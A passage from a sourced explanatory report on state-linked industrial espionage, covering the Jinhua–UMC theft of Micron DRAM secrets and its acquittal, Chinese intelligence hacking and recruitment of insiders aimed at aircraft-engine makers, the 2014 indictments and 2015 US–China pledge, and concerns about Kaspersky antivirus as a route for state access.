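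If CrowdStrike was right, Chinese soldiers spied on an American company to help a Chinese one in a lawsuit, which would put this episode at the top of the scale. But CrowdStrike was working for AMSC, it did not explain on the programme how it had identified the unit, and the Chinese government said it opposes all cyber attacks. Sinovel had received the turbine software the year before, so the break-in cannot have been its source. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking other American companies, but did not name AMSC as a victim.

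## Fujian Jinhua, UMC and Micron's memory designs

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, paid the Taiwanese company United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) to develop a memory chip. Sinovel had hired its supplier's engineer directly, but in this case UMC hired engineers who brought files from the American chipmaker Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving a stolen trade secret. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it in February 2024. By then it had spent more than five years on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods, software and technology.

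### Why China wanted its own memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of phones, computers and servers. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second. Manufacturers name each generation after an approximate feature size in nanometres. A 20nm chip is more advanced than a 25nm one because smaller features let the manufacturer fit more memory on each silicon wafer.

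The principle behind DRAM has been public for decades. The hard part is manufacturing the chips, which takes hundreds of steps and has to leave almost every capacitor working. A competitor can buy a chip and examine its structure, but cannot learn from it all the machine settings used to make it.

China spent $231.3 billion on imported chips in 2013, more than it spent on crude oil, according to *福建晋华与长鑫* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated DRAM, and Chinese companies had almost no experience making it. The government published a national plan for the chip industry in 2014, and prosecutors later said it had publicly named DRAM as an economic priority.

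Jinhua was founded in Fujian province in February 2016 solely to make DRAM. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018), Chinese government bodies gave it $5.65 billion, and its two main shareholders were state-owned enterprises. Huxiu puts the first phase of investment at about 37 billion yuan, roughly the same amount at 2016 exchange rates. Jinhua planned to start production in 2018 and make 60,000 wafers a month.

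Jinhua's ties to the Chinese state were much closer than those of Sinovel, in which the government held 18% of the shares. The state funded Jinhua specifically so that China could have the technology that prosecutors said the company stole. It may or may not have known about the files.

### From Micron to UMC

UMC was a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. It made logic chips, which process data, and had no advanced DRAM technology. Under its agreement with Jinhua, UMC would develop a 32nm DRAM process in Taiwan, Jinhua would build the factory to use it, and the two companies would jointly own the results. Jinhua would pay $300 million for development equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. Prosecutors dated the agreement to about January 2016, a month before Jinhua formally existed, while Huxiu dates the signing to May. Taiwan's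 economics ministry approved the deal in April.

The agreement was an ordinary way for a newcomer to buy expertise, but UMC also had to acquire that expertise, and it turned to Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. In September 2015 it hired the subsidiary's former president, Chen Zhengkun (also known as Stephen Chen), who had run the factory that made Micron's 25nm chip. From October 2015 Chen recruited former colleagues, including two managers, He Jianting (J.T. Ho) and Wang Yungming (Kenny Wang). In about January 2016 Chen helped negotiate the agreement with Jinhua and took charge of UMC's DRAM project.

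Ho joined UMC in November 2015. Prosecutors alleged that he took files on several generations of Micron's DRAM with him, and that Wang, who was still at Micron, sent him more. In the weeks before he left Micron in April 2016, Wang downloaded more than 900 files, ran a program to erase the traces, and searched online for news about the Chinese government's support for DRAM and about UMC's deal with Jinhua. He told Micron he was going to work for his family's business and signed a declaration that he had kept nothing, but he started at UMC immediately.

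Prosecutors identified seven of the files as trade secrets.

| File | Contents | Who allegedly took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25nm process document, 233 pages | Each manufacturing step, from start to finish | Wang |
| Implant conditions table | Settings for adding impurities to the silicon, for every type of transistor in the 25nm chip | Wang |
| Implant settings for factory software | Data that let Micron's tracking software monitor those steps | Wang |
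| 25nm design rules | How to layer the chip and how far apart to place its elements so that they don't interfere | Wang |
| 20nm process document, 302 pages | Steps for the next generation, and changes from 25nm | Ho and Wang |
| "1xnm" process document, 360 pages | Steps for Micron's most advanced chip at the time | Ho and Wang |
| "1xnm" process summary, 260 pages | How the process had changed between generations, and why | Ho and Wang |

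An eighth alleged secret was the whole collection, including the way Micron had combined public and private knowledge. Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion. That range is too wide to be much help in estimating what the files were worth to a company with a new factory and no working process. The lower figure is also the amount Jinhua had promised to pay UMC for its progress.

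### What UMC did with the files

The best-documented use of Micron's secrets was in UMC's design rules. In July or August 2016, a UMC employee told Wang to supply data for the rules, and Wang opened Micron's file from his Google Drive on a UMC laptop. Numbers from the file went into a UMC layout document approved on 1 August. UMC later admitted that Wang had used one file containing Micron's secrets to adjust UMC's design rules. Possession of the other files was easier to show than any effect on UMC's process.

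Prosecutors also alleged that five patents and a patent application, which UMC and Jinhua filed between September 2016 and March 2017, contained information that was the same as, or very similar to, that in Micron's 25nm and 20nm process documents, and that nobody could have obtained it by taking a chip apart. Ho was a named inventor on all of them. This evidence bears more directly on Jinhua because its name is on the patents, but the agreement made it a joint owner of whatever UMC developed. Patents are also public, so a company that knew the contents were stolen would have taken a considerable risk by publishing them where Micron could read them.

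In October 2016 UMC and Jinhua held a recruiting fair in northern California, which Chinese officials attended. The next day the mayors of Jinjiang and Quanzhou, two cities in Fujian, joined Chen on visits to American makers of chip equipment. Chen announced at the fair that UMC had transferred its DRAM technology to Jinhua. The indictment contains two versions of this announcement, one referring to a 25nm chip and the other to the 32nm design. If Chen did say 25nm, he was describing the generation he had made at Micron, which was more advanced than the one Jinhua had ordered. The mayors' presence shows that officials promoted a project their government had funded, but not that they knew about the files.

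### The raids and the Taiwanese verdict

UMC's computer department found Micron's material on Ho's computer. According to the facts UMC admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, Chen responded by approving two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, so that employees could use Micron's information without the computer department noticing. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices and the two engineers' homes in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. Investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops, and someone had reformatted the hard drive of the other.

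That later account moves some of the blame from UMC to the two engineers. In the indictment, prosecutors had alleged that a UMC employee told Ho and Wang to remove the devices. Chen left UMC in the month of the raids and became Jinhua's president, in charge of the factory.

In June 2020 the district court in Taichung sentenced three UMC employees for leaking Micron's secrets to Jinhua, according to Rohail Saleem's report on the technology site Wccftech. A higher court reduced the penalties in 2022. Jinhua was not a defendant in Taiwan, so the courts did not decide what its managers knew.

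### Micron's lawsuit and the Chinese response

Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in a federal court in California in December 2017. They responded with patent claims in China, and in July 2018 a Chinese court ordered Micron's Shanghai business to stop selling certain chips and its Xi'an business to stop making or importing several memory modules. Donald Trump told the United Nations in 2019 that a Chinese company had stolen Micron's designs and obtained patents, and that Micron "was banned from selling its own goods in China". This exaggerated the order, which covered only "selected Micron products" (bit-tech, 2018).

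UMC settled with Micron in 2021. Jinhua and Micron agreed in December 2023 to drop all claims against each other worldwide. Their agreement is weak evidence about who was right, because Micron had other reasons to settle. In May 2023 the Chinese government had barred Micron's chips from "critical infrastructure", citing cybersecurity. Micron promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant and sent its chief executive to China, according to *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post.

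Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) describes the 2023 ban as retaliation for Jinhua's place on the Entity List. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the two measures were more than four years apart and the United States had meanwhile imposed much broader limits on China's access to advanced chips.

### The listing and the indictment

The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 29 October 2018. It said that Jinhua would soon have large-scale DRAM capacity, which could threaten the long-term survival of American suppliers that made essential components for U.S. military systems. It added that Jinhua's technology was probably of American origin. A grand jury had already indicted Jinhua on 27 September, but the indictment remained sealed until 1 November, three days after the listing.

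The listing stopped the factory almost at once. The department's policy was to refuse licence applications by default. Huxiu reports that American equipment companies withdrew their staff from the site on the first day, halted installation and held back machines Jinhua had already ordered. Suppliers including Applied Materials and Lam Research ended technical support and stopped answering calls and emails. IBM ended support for the software that ran the production line. Two days later UMC, Jinhua's only source of process technology, suspended its work.

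Prosecutors charged Jinhua, UMC and the three men with conspiracy to commit economic espionage, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and receiving stolen secrets for the benefit of a foreign government or its instrumentality. As in the Pangang case, they treated the state-owned defendant, Jinhua, as a foreign instrumentality. The Justice Department said each company could be fined more than $20 billion. The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, republished the announcement as *PRC State-owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged with Economic Espionage* (2018). The Justice Department also filed a civil suit to block exports to the United States of any DRAM made with Micron's secrets.

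### UMC's guilty plea

On 28 October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to "one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret" (UMC 2020), the ordinary commercial offence under section 1832. It agreed to pay $60 million, serve three years of probation and help prosecutors with their case against Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage and conspiracy charges and the civil suit against UMC.

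The fine was the second largest in any American criminal trade secret case, but it was small compared with what the original charges could have brought. The eight secrets were valued at $400 million or more, and section 1832 would have allowed a fine of $1.2 billion even at that lowest valuation. The plea, however, covered only one count and one secret.

Jeffrey Rosen, then the deputy attorney general, said that UMC had stolen Micron's secrets so that China could become self-sufficient in memory chips "without spending its own time or money to earn it". But Jinhua had agreed to spend $700 million on the development, and the offence that UMC admitted did not require that China benefit. Bloomberg observed at the time, in a report carried by the South China Morning Post, that the plea left key questions about the deal unanswered. The most important question was what Jinhua had known.

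### The acquittal

Jinhua stood trial alone in 2023, before Judge Maxine Chesney and without a jury. Its chairman testified by video from China that the company "would never" use stolen trade secrets (Eslinger, 2023, *Fujian Jinhua Chair Says Co. Didn't Steal Micron Chip IP*). In closing arguments that September, prosecutors said that three Jinhua executives had conspired to steal Micron's memory technology (Eslinger, 2023, *Fujian Jinhua Execs Stole Micron IP, Feds Argue At Trial's End*).

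Chesney found Jinhua not guilty on 27 February 2024, according to court records cited in Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). She announced her decision orally, and her one-page order contains no substantive reasons. Bloomberg gave the fullest account, reporting that she concluded prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data.

Two of the three counts required an intention to benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality, but the third, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, did not. Chesney acquitted Jinhua on all three, so a failure to prove the link to the Chinese state cannot explain the whole result. That link was also the easiest part to prove, because the state had founded and funded the company. Prosecutors must therefore have failed to prove the theft itself.

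To prove conspiracy, prosecutors had to show that Jinhua had joined an agreement to steal, even if it never received any files. The receiving charge required proof that Jinhua possessed Micron's secrets and knew they were stolen. Bloomberg's summary does not make clear whether Chesney doubted that Micron's data had reached Jinhua, or accepted that it had but doubted that Jinhua knew where it came from.

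UMC's guilty plea could not fill either gap. American courts do not let prosecutors use one defendant's plea as proof that another is guilty, because the second defendant had no part in the bargain. UMC also admitted only what its own employees did in Taiwan. The facts published with the plea cover the laptops, the design rules and the hidden devices, but do not include anyone at Jinhua asking for Micron's files or seeing them. UMC promised to cooperate but evidently did not supply the missing proof.

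Chen was the prosecutors' best link between the two companies. UMC said he knew that his team was using Micron's information, and he became Jinhua's president in February 2017. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its senior managers know about their work for it, so prosecutors could argue that Jinhua knew about the theft from the day he took over. But UMC's statements about Chen did not bind Jinhua, and Chen was not in court to be questioned. Prosecutors would also have needed to show that the technology Jinhua possessed under his management still contained Micron's secrets, and the only use UMC admitted was in an early draft of its design rules.

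Chesney acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case, which is not a finding that the company was innocent. The acquittal is still better evidence about Jinhua's conduct than the dismissal of charges is about Pangang's, because Chesney had heard all the evidence. Yicai reported the next day that Jinhua said it had always acted within the law, a claim that goes further than the verdict.

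### A partner between the buyer and the theft

The agreement with UMC required Jinhua only to pay money and build a factory, which separated it from the conduct that prosecutors could prove. Engineers took the files from one Taiwanese company to another, and the emails, laptops and witnesses were in Taiwan.

A buyer in Jinhua's position can also say that it trusted a reputable supplier. Pangang bought its process from Walter Liew's small consultancy, and prosecutors alleged that Pangang's staff had asked for DuPont blueprints. UMC, by contrast, was a large company with shares traded in New York, and a government ministry had approved its contract. But Jinhua knew that UMC had never made advanced DRAM and that the man running the project had recently managed a Micron factory. Those facts should have prompted questions, but they don't prove that Jinhua knew of any theft, because hiring a competitor's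 engineers for their general skill is legal and is the usual way to enter the industry.

The payment terms could have encouraged theft even if nobody at Jinhua wanted it. UMC would earn $400 million by making progress on a technology it did not have, and its engineers could move faster with Micron's documents. American law treats a buyer who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if it knew, but prosecutors have to show that the buyer suspected a theft and chose not to look. That requires evidence from inside the buying company, which in this case was in China.

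The same separation would protect an innocent buyer whose contractor had cheated, so it is not evidence that Jinhua or the Chinese state planned the arrangement to hide a theft. It did not protect Jinhua commercially, because once UMC withdrew, Jinhua had a nearly finished factory and nobody to complete the process.

### Cleared but still listed

Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Jinhua had done, while the Commerce Department could list the company without a hearing if it had reasonable cause to believe that Jinhua posed a significant risk to American interests. The department's main stated reason was the amount of DRAM Jinhua was about to produce, which would have been the same if every design had been original. The acquittal weakened the department's suggestion that the technology was American, but not its concern about competition.

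Jinhua is probably still on the Entity List in late 2026. An acquittal does not remove a company automatically. The government committee that manages the list has to vote for removal and publish the change, and there is no sign that it has done so. Huxiu's August 2026 account of the company's recovery covers the settlements and the acquittal but mentions no removal.

Jinhua nevertheless makes custom DDR4, an older type of DRAM, on a 25nm process. It produces 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). About 90% goes to Huawei, itself on the Entity List since 2019. Huxiu reports that Jinhua planned to reach 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, a target it originally set for 2018. The Micron chip in the stolen files was also 25nm, which is suggestive but proves little after so many years, and no court has examined Jinhua's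 current process.

Because of the delay, Jinhua lost its chance to become China's main memory maker. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started in the same year with the same goal, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had 9.5% of global DRAM revenue. Huxiu attributes CXMT's success partly to its own research and its purchase of patents and licences that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker. That account is too favourable to CXMT, since a South Korean court convicted a former Samsung manager in 2025 of leaking DRAM technology to the company. CXMT also benefited from reaching mass production without being on the Entity List.

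## State hacking for China's C919 airliner

American prosecutors say Chinese intelligence officers organised a campaign to steal data from Western aerospace companies between 2010 and 2015. In the Jinhua case, by contrast, engineers carried Micron's files to a project that a Chinese state-owned company was paying for. The stolen aerospace data could have helped Chinese companies build an engine for the C919, a passenger jet meant to compete with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. In 2018 prosecutors charged two intelligence officers, six hackers and two insiders. A jury convicted another officer, Xu Yanjun, in 2021. Prosecutors have not charged any aircraft or engine maker.

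### An airliner with an imported engine

The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) began work on the C919 in 2008 and first flew it in 2017. COMAC assembles the plane but depends on a long chain of foreign suppliers, according to *How China Conducts Cyber Industrial Espionage* (2019), an article from the American defence industry association NDIA. COMAC chose CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aviation and the French company Safran, to supply the engine. CFM based that engine, the LEAP-1C, on its LEAP-X design.

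The LEAP-1C is a turbofan. A large fan at the front pushes most of the air around the engine's core, producing most of the thrust. The rest enters the core and burns with fuel to drive the fan. A bigger fan saves fuel, but its blades must be light and still withstand bird strikes, so GE and Safran make them from carbon-fibre composites. Inside the core, cooling channels and coatings protect the turbine blades from gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. A competitor can measure a finished blade but cannot easily work out how its maker laid the fibres or cast the metal.

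The Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), a state-owned group formed in August 2016, is developing the CJ-1000A, which is intended to replace the LEAP-1C engine. An early version was called the CJ-1000AX. COMAC still had no domestic engine ready in mid-2025, when the United States suspended LEAP-1C exports to it for several weeks.

### The break-ins

The American security company CrowdStrike published a reconstruction of the campaign in October 2019, based on several US indictments and its own tracking of the hackers, whom it calls Turbine Panda. It attributed the campaign to the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and blamed the same branch for the 2015 theft of personnel records from the US government.

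In *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Zha Rong, a division director in the Jiangsu branch, and Chai Meng, a section chief, supervised the campaign. It also alleged that a hacker, Liu Chunliang, coordinated the others and paid for the servers. Prosecutors charged only computer hacking, so they would not have had to prove that anyone meant to benefit China.

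The best-documented theft took place at an aerospace company in Arizona. On 30 May 2012 the hackers installed malware through an email with a malicious link, and nine days later they reached one of the company's servers. In December Liu sent another hacker, Ma Zhiqi, a login for that server and advice on packaging the data to avoid detection. In February 2013 someone used the same login and method to compress confidential files.

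The hackers also set traps on websites that their targets were likely to visit, a technique called a watering hole. They registered web addresses that resembled those of real companies, including one that swapped two letters in the name of Capstone Turbine, a Los Angeles manufacturer. They used an address imitating a Massachusetts aerospace company to control malware at both a San Diego technology company and the French engine manufacturer. Prosecutors linked all the intrusions they described to a small set of accounts used to manage web addresses, which is good evidence that one group was responsible. However, not every attack necessarily served the state. One of the hackers, Zhang Zhang-Gui, allegedly shared the malware with a friend, and the two used it for their own crimes.

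### Two insiders in Suzhou

When the hackers could not get into a company, a second officer recruited a Chinese employee to plant the malware, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. Prosecutors said the officer recruited two employees at the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou, Jiangsu province. Tian Xi was a product manager, and Gu Gen was responsible for the office's computer security.

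The officer met Tian at a Suzhou restaurant in November 2013. Later that month he offered to bring him "the horse", meaning a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as something harmless. He asked Tian to take the visiting French staff to dinner so that the officer could pretend to run into them. In December he asked three times whether Tian had planted the program. On 25 January 2014 Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive and texted, "The horse was planted this morning." Soon afterward the officer told Chai that he had briefed Zha.

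Gu's role was to warn the officers about what the company knew. In January he told the officer that managers were alerting staff to a fake email, and Chai confirmed that his team had sent it. In February American investigators told French officials that the laptop was contacting a suspicious web address. On 26 February the officer asked Chai whether the address belonged to Chai's group, because the French had told Gu to check it. Several hours later, someone deleted the address from Liu's account.

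CrowdStrike identified the officer who exchanged these messages as Xu Yanjun. It also noted that it had published a blog post about the hackers the day before the deletion (Paganini, 2019, *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years*), so the post may have added to their alarm.

The messages are the strongest evidence of state involvement in any of the cases so far. If they are genuine, intelligence officers chose the target, supplied the malware and reported the result to a superior on the same day. No court has tested the messages at a trial of the ten defendants. Government Technology's *Alleged Chinese Spies Indicted in US Aircraft Tech Hacking Case* reported that all ten were believed to be in China when prosecutors announced the charges. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the allegations "purely groundless and fabricated" (Fortune, 2018).

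### What the victims made

Prosecutors listed 13 victims and named only Capstone Turbine. They connected four of the others to the engine.

| Company, as prosecutors described it | Stated link to the engine | What the hackers allegedly did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French manufacturer with a Suzhou office | Helped to develop it | Infected a laptop, January 2014 |
| Arizona aerospace company | Made parts | Stole data from a server, 2012–13 |
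| Oregon aerospace supplier | Made parts | Stole commercial data, 2014–15 |
| Massachusetts aerospace company | Made parts | Broke in, then imitated its web address in other attacks |
| Multinational conglomerate | None | Little or no detail |
| Two British, one French and one Wisconsin aerospace company | None | Little or no detail |
| Capstone Turbine | None | Used its website as a trap |
| San Diego technology company | None | Got into about 40 computers |
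| Critical infrastructure company operating in San Diego | None | Little or no detail |
| Australian domain registrar | None | Used it to redirect the San Diego company's web addresses |

The French manufacturer is almost certainly Safran, and the engine a version of the LEAP, because prosecutors described a turbofan that a French and an American company were developing together. The prosecutors did not name the engine, the C919 or COMAC, or say which parts the Arizona, Oregon and Massachusetts companies made. CFM also sells LEAP engines for Airbus and Boeing planes, so data about the engine would have been useful to any competitor, even one not building for the C919.

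CrowdStrike connected the campaign to the C919 more directly. It named Honeywell, which fits the description of the conglomerate, among the suppliers the hackers attacked. Honeywell supplies the plane's wheels, brakes and other systems, but it also supplies many other aircraft, so the break-in alone does not show what the hackers wanted.

CrowdStrike's argument from timing is weaker still. Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner* reports CrowdStrike's observation that the first known break-in, at Capstone in January 2010, came a month after COMAC chose CFM. But Capstone makes small turbines for generating power, and the hackers used its website to reach other targets. Prosecutors said only that the conspiracy began no later than January 2010. The case for an engine-related campaign therefore rests mainly on the four companies that prosecutors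 linked to the engine, especially Safran, where officers worked for months to get in.

### Xu Yanjun and the GE engineer

Xu joined the Ministry of State Security in 2003 and rose to deputy director of a division in Jiangsu that collected foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, gives the fullest account of his methods. From 2013, he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give paid talks in China and tried to get confidential information from them there. Xu usually introduced himself as Qu Hui, an official of a provincial science association.

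In March 2017 a man claiming to run the international office at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics used LinkedIn to contact David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation. Zheng agreed to speak at the university during a family visit, but warned that he could not discuss GE's confidential work. He didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five restricted training files to his own computer without permission. After the talk he received $3,500, which he understood came from "Qu Hui".

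The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. On the FBI's instructions, he offered Xu another exchange but said GE was sending him to Europe instead of China. Xu asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer and told him how to produce it. He then asked Zheng to copy the files to a portable drive and bring the computer too. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, when he came to meet Zheng, and Belgium extradited him that October (Limaye (2018), in *Document*).

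Xu was carrying blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Police also found a photograph of a handwritten note with questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. At his trial in Cincinnati, Xu claimed he had wanted only public information. The appeals judges later pointed out that he would not have needed a false name and a cover story to get it. Xu had also warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email account.

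In November 2021 the jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes, Attempting to Steal*. A year later Judge Timothy Black sentenced him to 20 years in prison, made up of the 15-year maximum for economic espionage and five years of his trade secret sentence.

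Black based the sentencing range partly on an intended loss of about $50 million. He assumed that a Chinese competitor using GE's technology would have taken 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. Prosecutors preferred to use GE's development costs, which would have given a higher figure. Xu's lawyers called any loss speculative.

On appeal, Xu argued that prosecutors had combined separate schemes into one conspiracy, that a former CIA officer had told the jury what Xu intended, and that the sentence was too long. The appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence in July 2024 and issued an amended opinion that August. In November 2024, President Joe Biden granted Xu clemency as part of an exchange in which China released three Americans.

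The jury found that Xu, a Chinese officer, tried to steal a company's technology for his government's benefit. No court had found this about any official in the Pangang or Jinhua cases. The jury convicted Xu of attempt and conspiracy, so the verdict doesn't establish that China received GE's blade technology.

### What connects the spies to the aircraft makers

Prosecutors alleged that an unnamed Chinese state-owned aerospace company was developing a comparable engine during the hacking. It cannot have been AECC, which did not exist until 2016. The most likely candidate is the engine business of AVIC, a state-owned aerospace group whose commercial engine programme later passed to AECC. COMAC is less likely because it builds aircraft and had already arranged to buy the C919's engine from CFM, though it would still have gained from a domestic engine that no foreign government could withhold.

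CrowdStrike was careful about how the ministry might have chosen its targets, writing that state-owned companies "are believed to" help identify gaps in important projects and that the intelligence services are then "likely" told to fill them. In a passage Paganini quotes, it called the process "relatively opaque". Kozy (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, suggested that a defence industry regulator probably turns technology gaps into instructions for the intelligence services. Kozy used to work for CrowdStrike, so his view is not independent support for the company's account.

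CrowdStrike also treated several separate prosecutions as evidence of one campaign, though prosecutors did not charge them as a single conspiracy. One was the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE Power engineer who is not the David Zheng whom Xu pursued. A jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he received two years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*.

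The best evidence of contact between the ministry and the industry comes from Xu's trial. He organised the foreign engineers' visits with Chinese specialists from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing university. The specialists met him beforehand, attended the talks, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. The appeals judges wrote that the specialists met Xu "to learn about the desired technology", which suggests that Xu briefed them, but the judges did not say whether the companies had first told Xu what they wanted. James Olson, the former CIA officer, testified that one of Xu's lists looked like the requests technical experts give an intelligence service, but he was judging it against normal practice.

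The evidence that the stolen data was delivered to Chinese manufacturers is weaker. NDIA cited CrowdStrike as saying that the hackers passed CFM's data back to COMAC, but CrowdStrike's published wording is less definite. According to SecurityWeek and Paganini, CrowdStrike saw the Chinese engine's resemblance to the LEAP-1C in dimensions and fan blades as a sign that it had benefited. Some resemblance is inevitable when two engines have to fit under the same wing and produce similar thrust. A comparison of manufacturing methods or internal design data would be far more revealing, but nobody has published one. China's continuing dependence on the imported engine suggests that whatever it obtained was not enough to build a replacement quickly. The ministry may also have wanted the data partly for military engines, since Xu's job covered both military and commercial technology.

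The theft ranks at the top of the scale of state involvement because intelligence officers allegedly carried it out. How much the companies knew is a separate question, and prosecutors have not publicly traced the stolen engine data to anyone at a Chinese manufacturer.

### The 2014 charges against military officers

In an earlier American case, the hackers and companies were more closely linked. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese military unit that CrowdStrike later blamed for the break-in at AMSC. The American security company Mandiant had exposed the unit's hacking in 2013. Prosecutors named six victims, including the nuclear engineering company Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and the aluminium producer Alcoa. The charges included economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

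Several of the victims were doing business with Chinese state-owned companies or fighting them in trade disputes when the officers allegedly broke in. Westinghouse was building nuclear power plants in China with a state-owned partner in 2010 when one officer allegedly stole its designs for pipes and their supports. Much of the other material was commercial. The hackers allegedly took cost information and privileged messages with lawyers from the American arm of the solar panel maker SolarWorld while the company was pursuing a trade complaint against Chinese competitors.

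Prosecutors also alleged that Chinese companies had hired Unit 61398 for computing work. They said the unit assigned one of the five officers to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including work on a "secret" database of information about the iron and steel industry and American companies. If true, a state-owned company was a customer of military hackers, a much stronger connection than any prosecutors described in the engine case. However, the database could have been filled with public information, so the work does not show that the company hired the unit to steal. Prosecutors described the stolen data as useful to Chinese companies but did not charge any of them with receiving it. China denied the allegations, and none of the officers has stood trial.

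### The 2015 pledge

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge allowed ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. It was hard to enforce because a government could claim it had stolen an engine design for military use.

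Commercial hacking from China fell around this time, but the pledge was probably not the main reason. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep decline in break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese, beginning in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The charges against the five officers, the publicity about their unit, and the reorganisation of the Chinese military, which Xi announced in 2015 after years of planning, may all have contributed. The pledge was not what ended the aerospace campaign either, since the last activity in the indictment was in May 2015, when the Oregon supplier found and removed the malware.

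Kozy concluded that the Ministry of State Security became China's lead agency for economic espionage after 2015, and that its hacking had increased markedly by 2022. He thought that better concealment and the use of contractors had helped it replace the military. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies and their service providers in a campaign that had continued into that year. The prosecutors alleged that the men worked with the ministry's Tianjin branch, and American officials said the hacking broke the pledge. These were allegations, but together with security companies' findings they make it likely that the pledge did not hold for long.

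Xu pursued the GE engineer in 2017 and 2018, when the pledge was supposed to be in force. But the pledge covered theft by computer, and Xu was trying to persuade the engineer to hand over files at a meeting in Belgium.

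## Kaspersky Lab and state access through a security vendor

An antivirus company already has software on its customers' computers, with permission to read almost everything there, whereas Chinese officers needed an employee with a USB drive to get malware into the French engine manufacturer's office. Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, is one of the largest antivirus companies. Since 2017 American officials have argued that the Russian government could use the software to reach customers' files whether or not the company agreed. No prosecutor has charged Kaspersky with stealing trade secrets, and the United States banned its products mainly because of what the Russian state could make the company do.

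### How antivirus software reads and sends files

An antivirus program compares the files on a computer with signatures, patterns that identify malicious software. Some signatures match one known program. Others match features that a family of malware shares, so they catch new variants but also flag some harmless files. Malware can hide in documents and compressed archives, so the program must be able to open them. It must also remove malware that has taken control of the machine. It therefore runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has more power than ordinary programs.

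An antivirus maker constantly sends out new signatures, and can change what the program looks for without the customer noticing. The program can also upload copies of suspicious files for the maker's analysts to study. Kaspersky's system for this, the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), can also collect a computer's location, the websites its user visits and the names of user accounts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department order that banned Kaspersky's sales.

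These functions are normal for the industry, but they could also be used for espionage. An analyst could write a signature that matches a phrase found only in secret documents, wait for a computer to report a match, and collect the file. A customer would struggle to notice, because antivirus software needs a permanent encrypted connection to its maker that nobody else can inspect, as Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, noted in *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022).

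### The files from an NSA employee's computer

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen secrets about American hacking methods from the home computer of a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. He had taken classified files home, and the hackers had reportedly spotted them through his Kaspersky software. Later reports identified him as Nghia Pho, an NSA employee rather than a contractor, who pleaded guilty that December to keeping classified material at his Maryland home.

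Days after the Journal's story, the New York Times reported that the Americans had found out from Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use its software to search computers for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials, and neither the American nor the Israeli government has published the evidence. In 2015 Kaspersky disclosed an intrusion using malware called Duqu 2.0, which many researchers linked to Israel, and it later said it had found no other. The intrusion makes it plausible that Israeli officers could see inside the company, but doesn't show what they saw.

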